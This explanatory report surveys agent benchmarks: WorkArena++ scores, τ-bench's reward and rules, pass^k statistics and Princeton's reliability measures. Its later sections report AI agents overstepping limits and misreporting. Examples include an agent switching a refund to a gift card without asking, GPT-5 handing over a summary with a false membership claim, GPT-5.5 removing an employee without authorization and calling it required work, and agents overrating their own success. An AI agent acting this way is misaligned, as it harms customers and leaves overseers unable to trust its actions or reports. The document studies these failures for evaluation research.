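The researchers conclude that most failures came from planning and reasoning rather than trouble with the interface. Their examples do not settle this, because the researchers give no counts and several of the examples, such as the mistyped identifier and the closed tab, involve operating the page. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate. An agent that keeps clicking a search box has trouble with the interface, but a better planner would have tried something else after the second click.

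### L2 scores since 2024

By December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues had run six models on the same kind of 235-instance test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of L2, which they suggest may be because Anthropic trained it for computer use. The 235 runs averaged 33.8 steps and cost about $300 in total.

A newer version of GPT-4o scored 8.5% without screenshots. The researchers compare this with an earlier score of 3.8%, but that agent had screenshots. The earlier text-only agent scored 3.0%. They suggest that further training may have improved the model's reasoning, or that the public benchmark may have been included in its training data. They also changed a setting that controls how much of its earlier reasoning the agent sees, so part of the gain could come from the harness.

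OpenAI's o1-mini scored 56.7% on L1, almost the same as Claude's 56.4%, but only 14.9% on L2. If L2 measured only how reliably an agent performs single operations, the two models should have had similar L2 scores. So L2 seems to measure something more, such as keeping track of a long task or recovering from mistakes, although the scores alone don't show which.

In August 2025, GPT-5 reached 69.4% within the usual 50 steps, according to jaiswala's leaderboard submission. GPT-5-mini scored 47.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.4%. The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, completed 40.6% of L1 but only 3.4% of L2, much like GPT-4o a year earlier.

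| Model | Results published | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | July 2024 | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | December 2024 | 45.5% | 8.5% | not run |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 56.7% | 14.9% | not run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | 56.4% | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | August 2025 | 63.3% | 40.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 60.6% | 47.7% | not reported |
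| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 79.1% (30 steps) | 69.4% | 11.5% (100 steps) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | 79.7% | 41.6% (different set of tasks) | not reported |

Gemini 3 Pro's L2 result can't be reliably compared with GPT-5's, although it looks much weaker. Lù and Reddy tested Gemini 3 Pro on 185 of the L2 workflows instead of the standard 235 instances, and they used a newer version of WorkArena in which some tasks have changed. Only 147 of their 185 tasks match those in the December 2024 runs.

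Lù and Reddy put 57 of the 185 tasks in a dashboard category, and no model completed any of them. Yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% of the L1 questions about charts correctly, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90%. In 2024, GPT-4o with screenshots also completed a few L2 tasks that involved reading charts. L2 dashboard tasks are harder than the L1 questions, because the agent may have to calculate a median from the chart and then act on it, but the failure of every model on all 57 tasks suggests a fault in the tasks or the setup.

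Without the dashboard tasks, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored between 57% and 60%. This is a range because the published category scores add up to slightly less than the overall score. GPT-5 may also have had trouble with dashboards, but nobody has published its L2 results by type of task.

Smaller models remain far behind. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, completed 18.9% of the same 185 tasks, and the 9-billion-parameter version completed 2.2%. After Lù and Reddy trained the smaller model on Gemini 3 Pro's successful runs on other websites, it completed 9.7%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that involve filtering.

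### L3 scores since 2024

L3 scores have risen much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed one of 235 tasks in December 2024. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues did not run the other models on L3. They either repeated the zeros from the original study or entered zeros without testing, because they did not expect the weaker models to succeed.

Claude's L3 runs were shorter than its L2 runs, averaging 25.0 steps against 33.8, even though L3 also requires finding the article and closing the ticket. Since so few runs succeeded, many must have failed well before the 50-step limit. An agent that closes its ticket too soon, like the one in the 2024 examples, would produce this pattern.

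GPT-5 completed 69.4% of L2 tasks with a limit of 50 steps. In August 2025, it completed 11.5% of L3, or 27 tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. Both levels cover the same workflows, so most of the drop must come from what L3 adds, which is having to understand the ticket, find and apply the rules, and close the ticket properly.

Nobody has published an analysis of GPT-5's failures showing which of these matters most. Memory is one candidate, because once the agent leaves the ticket or the article, it keeps only the details it wrote down in its reasoning, and a missing hashtag or rule can ruin the rest of the run. Saving the ticket is another, since most of the human participants had trouble with it. If GPT-5 often did the work correctly and then forgot to press "Update", its 11.5% score would greatly understate how well it handled the workflows.

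There seems to be no published L3 result from 2026, so GPT-5's 11.5% is the latest available. It is weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 would perform. On *WebArena-Pro*, a different benchmark for web agents published in November 2026, the coding agents Codex (with GPT-6.1 Sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) each completed 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps. GenericAgent, the harness behind the 2025 and 2026 scores in the table, reached at most 30.3% with the models tested, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coding agents ran newer models, so the harness accounts for only part of that gap, but agents like these would very likely score higher than GPT-5 on L3.

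## τ-bench: serving a customer under a company's rules

In WorkArena++'s L3 tasks, agents have to look up the company's rules. In τ-bench, an agent working for the shop or the airline has the rules in its prompt from the start, but it has to learn its task from the simulated customer.

### The database and the functions

The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's contains 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can see these records only by calling functions. The shop has seven functions that change the database and eight that don't, such as one that looks up an order. The airline has six that change the database and seven that don't.

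Each of the shop's products comes in several versions, each with its own ID number. One version of the water bottle, for example, is blue stainless steel, holds a liter and costs $54.04. To exchange an item, the agent has to find the ID of the version the customer wants and pass it to the exchange function.

### The rules, and who enforces them

The policy document explains the database, the company's procedures and the restrictions on what the agent may do. The shop's rules are close to common sense. Customers can cancel or change a pending order once, and return or exchange items from a delivered order once. They can exchange a water bottle for a different water bottle, but not for another type of product, such as a lamp.

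The airline's rules are more complicated, and the agent often has to combine them with facts from the database. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 6 p.m. the day before. Under the policy, customers cannot change basic economy tickets, but they can cancel them within 24 hours of booking. The agent's prompt gives the current time as 3 p.m., so 21 hours have passed, and the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

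The functions enforce only some of the rules. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error and nothing changes. But the booking function does not check the baggage allowance, and the agent has to enter the number of bags to charge for. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership level and cabin class, and each extra bag costs $50. For example, a gold member flying alone in business class gets four free bags, so a fifth should be charged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists a run in which GPT-5 should have charged a customer $50 for an extra bag but entered zero.

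*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 separate rules in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Software could check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation, using only the values in a function call. Checking the other 29 also requires the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. For example, the agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. The count involves some judgment, but even if three borderline rules moved to the first group, 26 would remain in the second.

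All five cancellation rules are in the second group. The policy states under both flight changes and cancellations that the functions do not check certain rules and that the agent must check them.

A company could build more of these checks into its software. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an addition to τ²-bench's airline domain that checks every write call against a set of rules and the current database, and returns an error if the call breaks a rule. Yao and colleagues left such decisions to the agent because human customer service staff have similar freedom.

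### The customer and the hidden goal

In the original test, GPT-4 plays the customer. Its prompt contains the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. It receives the conversation but not the agent's function calls, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

Each task also has an annotation, which the agent never sees. It lists the write calls in a correct solution and, for some tasks, the facts the agent has to tell the customer.

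In one of the shop's tasks, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. GPT-4 must make both requests together. If only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save her. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so Davis cannot have both. A correct run goes roughly as follows:

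1. The agent identifies Davis and looks up her order. The bottle cost $54.04, so she would get that much back by returning it.
2. It looks up the available pet beds and office chairs, finds the cheapest version of each, and works out that the exchange would save her $41.64.
3. It explains that she can do only one of the two and gives her both amounts.
4. Davis chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return function with the order number, the bottle's ID and her credit card.

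Only the last step changes the database. It sets the order's status to "return requested". Because the shop exchanges items only from orders marked "delivered", Davis can no longer exchange the bed and chair, and the agent cannot correct the mistake if it started with the wrong request.

### The reward

The score for a run, called the reward, is the product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

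The first, $r_{\text{action}}$, is 1 if the final database matches the one that the annotated write calls would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second, $r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts, which in this task means the character strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent has to pass both checks to get $r = 1$.

Here is how four possible runs of the task would score:

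| What the agent does | $r_{\text{action}}$ | $r_{\text{output}}$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both amounts, asks Davis to confirm and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both amounts and returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that never asks for confirmation breaks a rule but still gets full credit, because the database ends up the same whether or not it asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to show that a run succeeded. They chose to check the database because doing so is fast and objective, and because the test was already hard enough for the models of 2024.

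The text check is also crude. An agent that wrongly told Davis the exchange would cost her an extra $41.64 would still pass, because its message contains the right digits.

### What full credit can hide

Later researchers have looked at how often agents break rules without losing credit. One common fault is to change a record without looking it up first. On airline tasks that require a change, Kang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of its changes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before 14.7%. These percentages cover both failed and successful runs, so they don't show how many of the successful runs had this fault.

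Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on both domains and had GPT-5 check each transcript for broken rules, false statements, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs had at least one fault. GPT-5's share was at the low end in both domains. If only faultless runs counted, its success rate in the shop would fall from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%.

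The researchers then read all 131 of the faulty airline successes and agreed with GPT-5's verdict in about 95% of cases. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check doesn't show how many faults GPT-5 missed. The percentages also give a misquoted rule the same weight as an unauthorized cancellation.

Some of the faults would be serious for a real company or customer. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking was moving a customer's flight to the next day, and the customer asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The function rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The annotated solution also used the gift card, so the database matched and the run got full credit. The agent had also told the customer that one of the new flights left at 5 p.m., but the database listed it at 11 p.m.

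In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a gold member. It got full credit because it had made no changes to the database, but the colleague might have relied on the summary and paid her compensation.

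### Writing tasks with one correct outcome

Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If Davis's instructions did not include a preference for saving money, she might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. The annotation would match only one of these choices, so the agent would fail the other run even if it had handled her request correctly.

To build each domain, Yao and colleagues first designed the database structure, functions and policy by hand, as simplified versions of what real companies use. They then had GPT-4 write code to generate the users, orders and flights, and fixed minor bugs in the code themselves.

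Writing the tasks took the most care. The researchers drafted a customer's instructions, ran the task with an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, read the conversation, and revised anything ambiguous. They repeated this until they were confident only one outcome was possible. To annotate a task, they could copy the agent's function calls and correct them. They also ran each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and checked the ones it rarely or never completed.

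The researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. They were likely to find and fix an ambiguous instruction if it made GPT-4-turbo fail, but they could easily have missed one that confused only models that ask different questions or work in a different order. The tasks may therefore be slightly fairer to GPT-4-turbo and similar models than to others.

The 2024 scores are consistent with such a bias but do not prove it. GPT-4o led Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus by 17 points on the shop tasks, where the researchers had done the 40-run check, and by only half a point on the airline tasks. But GPT-4o may simply have been better at the shop tasks.

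### Scores in 2024

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models in the original study, completing 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
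| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

These are averages over single runs. GPT-4o's chance of completing a retail task in all of eight runs was below 25%.

Mixtral did much better on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks, although the airline has the harder rules. One possible reason is that many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids. Kang and colleagues counted 24 such tasks among τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. In these tasks, the correct result is often an unchanged database, so an agent that does very little may pass without understanding the rule.

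All the models except Llama 3 used native function calling, a format built into the model's interface. Yao and colleagues also tried two formats in which the agent writes its function calls as ordinary text. In ReAct, the model writes a thought before each action, and in the other format it writes only the action. On the retail tasks, the strongest models did best with native function calling, followed by ReAct. Writing out thoughts helped with the text format, but giving the function-calling agents a "think" function did not improve their scores. The researchers suggest this is because most of these models were not trained to reason that way.

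A retail task cost about $0.38 for the GPT-4o agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. Almost 96% of the agent's cost was for input, mostly because the prompt contains the whole policy and all the function descriptions. At those prices, running all 115 retail tasks once costs about $70. The paper says around $200, which would be about right for three runs.

### Removing the policy

Yao and colleagues reran the tasks without the policy in the prompt to find out how much the agents relied on the rules.

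| Model | Domain | With policy | Without policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Retail | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Airline | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the policy, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points in the shop. The paper does not give the number of runs for this test, but with three runs per task, the standard error of the difference would be almost 4 points by the simple formula, so the loss could be due to chance. Sensible use of the functions was evidently enough for most of the tasks GPT-4o could complete. It still had the functions' descriptions and error messages, which may have made up for part of the missing policy.

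A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules, because the agent may be relying on common sense that happens to agree with the shop's policy.

On the airline tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o lost 22.4 points without the policy, about two thirds of its score, which is far too much to be chance. An agent cannot guess how many free bags a gold member gets. It also has little reason to refuse to cancel an ineligible ticket, since the function will cancel it anyway. So GPT-4o did use the airline's rules when it had them, although it still failed about two thirds of the tasks.

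GPT-3.5 did about equally badly on the airline tasks with and without the policy. Yao and colleagues conclude that it could not handle rules this complex.

GPT-4o's starting score of 33.2% on the airline tasks differs from the 35.2% in the main results, while the other three starting scores match. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from a separate set of runs or a typo. Using 35.2% would make the loss 24.4 points and would not change the conclusion.

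### How GPT-4o failed in the shop

Yao and colleagues also read through the 40 failures from one run of GPT-4o on each of the 115 retail tasks. Four were caused by a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then corrected. They sorted the other 36 by cause.

In 20 of the 36 cases (about 55%), the agent used or gave wrong information. In 12 of these, it called a function with a wrong value. For example, one customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB power. Only one lamp in stock fitted, but the agent picked another, and the simulated customer approved the choice without checking the lamp's features. In the other eight, the agent told the customer something wrong or left out something the customer had asked for, such as a tracking number.

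In nine failures (25%), the agent made a wrong decision under the rules. In one, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". An agent can call the exchange function only once per order, so the policy requires it to list all the items first. The agent exchanged one item immediately, so the customer could no longer exchange the second.

In the last seven (19%), the agent completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to correct the address on every order where it was wrong, but the agent stopped after checking one order. Tasks that required more changes to the database were generally harder.

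Weaker agents also made basic mistakes more often. GPT-4o called functions with nonexistent IDs an average of 0.46 times per retail task, while GPT-3.5 did so 2.08 times with native function calling and 6.34 times when it wrote only actions, as text.

The 25% figure probably underestimates how often agents broke the rules. The researchers read only failed runs, and an agent that skips the confirmation but makes the right change still passes. They also analyzed only the shop, where rules matter less. At the airline, wrong decisions may well have caused a larger share of the failures.

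### Scores and rule-following since 2024

Retail scores rose quickly. Within a year of the launch, Sierra reported that the best models were passing 80%, and Anthropic was using τ-bench to present new versions of Claude. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 averaged 79% on retail tasks and 60% on airline tasks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 81.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks. Some of the original airline tasks had faults, such as past dates that made the request impossible, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set.

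The tests by Kang and colleagues also separate tasks in which the agent should refuse from tasks in which it should make a change. GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four of its runs on 18 of the 24 refusal tasks, but on only 5 of the 26 tasks that required a change. To make a change, the agent has to apply all the relevant rules and get every value right, while to refuse it has to recognize that a request is forbidden and leave the database alone. These results suggest that GPT 5.4 had more trouble making changes correctly than refusing requests, though an agent can pass a refusal task without knowing why the request is forbidden.

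Agents in 2026 still break rules that they have read. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a July benchmark that tests agents on long company handbooks, reports that agents often carry out the check a rule requires and then act against its result. In the failed runs, the agents found the handbook, quoted from it and cited the sections they claimed to have followed. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed an employee from a company's systems without authorization and reported this as required work. The researchers recommend that, for now, companies enforce their most important rules with software outside the model that can block a forbidden function call before it takes effect.

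## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

A τ-bench agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task. Pass@k, an older measure from tests of code generation, is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of the $k$ runs. Both are averaged over tasks.

Pass@k is useful when someone can try several times and keep the best result. A programmer can have an agent write ten versions of a function, run automatic tests on each and keep one that passes. A shop can't do this with a return, because the agent's first attempt already changes the customer's order. The shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and pass^k measures that consistency.

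A customer usually deals with the agent only once, so their chance of good service is the ordinary success rate, pass^1. Pass^k matters more to the company, which has to decide which requests to give the agent. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of request, the company can send those to human staff, but it can't safely leave any kind to an agent that sometimes fails on all of them.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

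Suppose a researcher runs a task $n$ times and the agent succeeds $c$ times. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose a group of $k$ runs from the $n$. In $\binom{c}{k}$ of these groups every run is a success, and in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ every run is a failure. The estimates are the share of groups with only successes and the share with at least one success, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

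If the task's true success rate is $p$, all the runs in a group of $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$. The share of all-success groups therefore equals $p^k$ on average for any number of runs $n$ that is at least $k$.

Here is an example with two tasks and eight runs of each. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight.

| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 70/70 = 1 | 1 − 0/70 = 1 |
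| B | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1/70 ≈ 0.014 | 1 − 1/70 ≈ 0.986 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.507 | 0.993 |

For task B, only one of the 70 groups contains all four successes, and only one contains all four failures. On the same 16 runs, the agent's score is almost perfect by pass@4 but mediocre by pass^4.

Raising each task's observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). For task B, this method gives 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, more than four times the estimate in the table. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 50% and a researcher uses two runs to estimate pass^2. The correct value is 0.25, but this method averages 0.375 because it gives partial credit when only one of the two runs succeeds.

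*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on τ-bench's successor, wrongly defines pass^$k$ in its survey of related work as the fraction of $k$ runs that succeed. That fraction is the ordinary success rate, which, unlike pass^$k$, does not fall as $k$ grows.

### Why uneven difficulty raises pass^k

The agent in the example has an average success rate of 0.75, and 0.75⁴ is 0.316, well below its pass^4 of 0.507. The lower figure would be right if the agent had a 75% chance of succeeding on each task. But it always succeeds on task A, so its pass^4 can't fall below 0.5, however badly it does on task B.

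The same holds for any set of tasks. If the tasks have true success rates $p_i$, then

$$\text{average of } p_i^k \;\ge\; (\text{average of } p_i)^k$$

For $k$ above 1, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends the point to other conditions that repeated runs can share, such as a prompt template.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸) if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61.2% if it had always passed or always failed each task. The result lies between these extremes, so GPT-4o's failures were concentrated on some tasks, but it was also unreliable on many tasks that it sometimes completed.

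An agent that always completes 24% of the tasks and has a 49% chance on each of the others would fit these results. The real pattern was probably more varied, since success rates ranged widely from task to task when Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo.

Agents that write software show the same clustering. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If all the problems were equally difficult for it, it would be expected to solve only 0.5% every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, and 12 of them in all five.

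More recent models are still inconsistent on airline tasks. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 had a pass^4 of 46% on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks.

### Where the variation comes from

The variation between runs comes from the language models playing the customer and the agent, since the same function call on the same data always has the same result. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1 for the simulated customer and 0 for the agent, so the agent should always choose the most likely next word.

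A model's output can vary even at temperature 0, because small rounding differences, which depend on how the computer groups and schedules its calculations, can change which word is most likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences led to different solutions. In τ-bench, differences in the customer's wording can also make runs diverge early. If the customer mentions only one of two requests in the first message, the agent may act on that request before it learns about the other.

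Agents seem to vary more in the details of their actions than in their general plan. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same functions in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the values they passed to those functions were less similar, at 0.69. This variation can be a problem in customer service, since wrong values were the most common cause of GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench's retail tasks.

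### How many runs are enough?

With few runs, a single failure can change the pass^k estimate a great deal. If an agent fails once in $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is $(n-k)/n$. For pass^8, this is 0 after eight runs, 0.5 after 16 and 0.75 after 32.

With exactly eight runs per task, pass^8 has only one yes-or-no result for each task. Its standard error on the 50 airline tasks can therefore reach 7 percentage points, even as a measure of performance on those tasks alone. For the ordinary success rate, the same 400 runs give a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

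Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimate for one task with true success rate $p$:

$$\text{variance} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k} w_j\, p^{2k-j}\Big) - p^{2k}$$

Here $w_j$ is the chance that two groups of $k$ runs, each chosen at random from the $n$, have exactly $j$ runs in common. Groups that share many runs tend to succeed or fail together, so the 70 possible groups of four from eight runs provide far less information than 70 separate experiments. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, the standard error of pass^4 (the square root of the variance) is about 0.48 with four runs and 0.32 with eight.

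Researchers don't know $p$, so they have to use the observed success rate in the formula. If every run succeeds, the formula gives an error of zero, which is misleading because an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of passing all of its runs when there are eight.

Extra runs, like WorkArena's ten seeds, are a poor substitute for more tasks when the aim is to predict performance on other work. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 runs each. The correct standard error for new tasks of the same kind was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave only 2.5.

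Researchers need many runs to measure small improvements, even on a large test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 coding problems takes about nine runs per problem, and a 1-point gain takes about 36. τ-bench has a tenth as many airline tasks, so detecting the same gains there would take roughly ten times as many runs per task if the results varied similarly.

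Repeating runs does not correct for faulty tasks. If the expected answer is wrong and no agent can match it, the task scores zero at every $k$, which lowers the highest possible airline score by 2 points. A task that an agent can pass by doing nothing may add 2 points at every $k$. If an instruction is ambiguous and a capable agent passes half the time, the task lowers that agent's pass^1 by 1 point but its pass^8 by almost 2 points. Ambiguous tasks can therefore make an agent look less consistent than it is.

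### Princeton's measure of consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set of measures. The researchers, at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with known errors, and 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times and scored the agents on four dimensions:

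| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when requests are reworded, functions fail or data formats change |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks certain rules, and how serious the violations are |

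For a task with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, the score for consistency of outcome is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. It is 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Unlike pass^k, this score is 1 for an agent that fails every time.

The first version of the study had an error in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The average was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The March 2026 scores in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* appear to come from the old formula, since each matches a whole number of tasks out of 26.

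Together with the success rates, these old scores still give a range for pass^5. The agent with the highest success rate, 83.1%, got the same result in all five runs on 20 of the 26 tasks. To reach 108 successes in 130 runs, it must have passed between 17 and 20 tasks every time, for a pass^5 between 65% and 77%. Another agent succeeded in 78.5% of its runs but got the same result every time on only 13 tasks, so its pass^5 was between 38% and 50%. The two agents' success rates differed by less than five points, but their pass^5 differed by at least 15.

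### What pass^k leaves out

An agent that forgets to tell a customer one required amount gets the same score as an agent that cancels the wrong flight. To distinguish failures by severity, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the transcripts and look for violations such as unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions made under pressure from the customer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which the researchers list as a limitation.

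A company could tolerate more failures if the agent reliably passed doubtful cases to a human. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a run to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. On τ-bench, the agents were severely overconfident, although newer Claude models did somewhat better. Most models' ratings distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell them apart. A company that let an agent act alone whenever it reported high confidence would therefore have let through many of the failures.

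In the repeated runs that pass^k measures, the customer's wording varies somewhat, but the customer's wishes, the functions and the records stay the same. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency, reworded instructions and technical faults separately, because an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions and still fail when something changes.

Rabanser and colleagues tested such changes by rewriting requests with typos and abbreviations, renaming data fields, changing date formats and making function calls fail. On τ-bench, the success rates of most of the recent models fell only slightly. The result for failing calls is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The researchers introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but in their published procedure the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. As a result, only about 2% of all calls would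 end in an error that the agent had to handle.

### Has reliability risen as fast as the success rate?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability has improved less than their success rates. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious failures. Over about two years of model releases, success rates rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton's tracker, which covers both tests, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87.

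These numbers are not fully comparable because the two scales work differently. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and many robustness scores were already close to the maximum, so that third had little room to rise. Consistency of outcome can also fall as an agent improves. An agent that goes from failing a task every time to passing it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on that measure. The agent with the lowest success rate on the tracker scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. This may help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones.

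The researchers respond to the related objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with a 100% success rate would be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how predictably they fail.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is better evidence of unreliability, because an agent can narrow it by failing more consistently only if it also succeeds less often. The Princeton researchers found a substantial gap for every model. Their setup may understate the problem, since they set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, and a company that used a higher setting to get better results might see more variation. They also used only one harness for each test, so a different harness could make the same models more or less consistent.

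## Simulated customers, and customers who must act themselves

Every τ-bench score depends on two language models, the agent and the user simulator that plays the customer. If the simulated customer gives a wrong order number or ends the conversation early, the agent may fail a task it could have completed. If the customer volunteers everything in the first message, the agent may pass without asking any questions.

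### What the simulated customer knows

*τ²-Bench*, released in June 2025, divides the customer's hidden instructions into parts: the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. In an example from Barres and colleagues, Ivan Hernandez wants to cancel an air purifier he ordered. He knows his name and zip code but doesn't remember his email address, so an agent that asks for it has to identify him another way. He will cancel the whole order if he has to, but only if the refund can go to a gift card.

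The simulator also receives general rules. Although it has all the customer's details from the start, it should reveal them only when the agent asks. It should also treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown and continue the conversation until the customer's goal is met.

### Revealing, inventing and forgetting

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how often simulators break these rules. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tested seven models as the customer, on 375 tasks from retail, airline, telecom and a newer banking domain. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several pass-or-fail criteria for each task, based on the customer's instructions, and then graded the conversations.

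The simulated customers' most common fault was revealing information too early. One opened the conversation by giving his name and phone number before the agent asked for either. In successful runs with customers like this, the agent got the same credit while making about one fewer function call on average and asking fewer questions. Its success rate hardly changed, so nobody would notice the fault from the scores.

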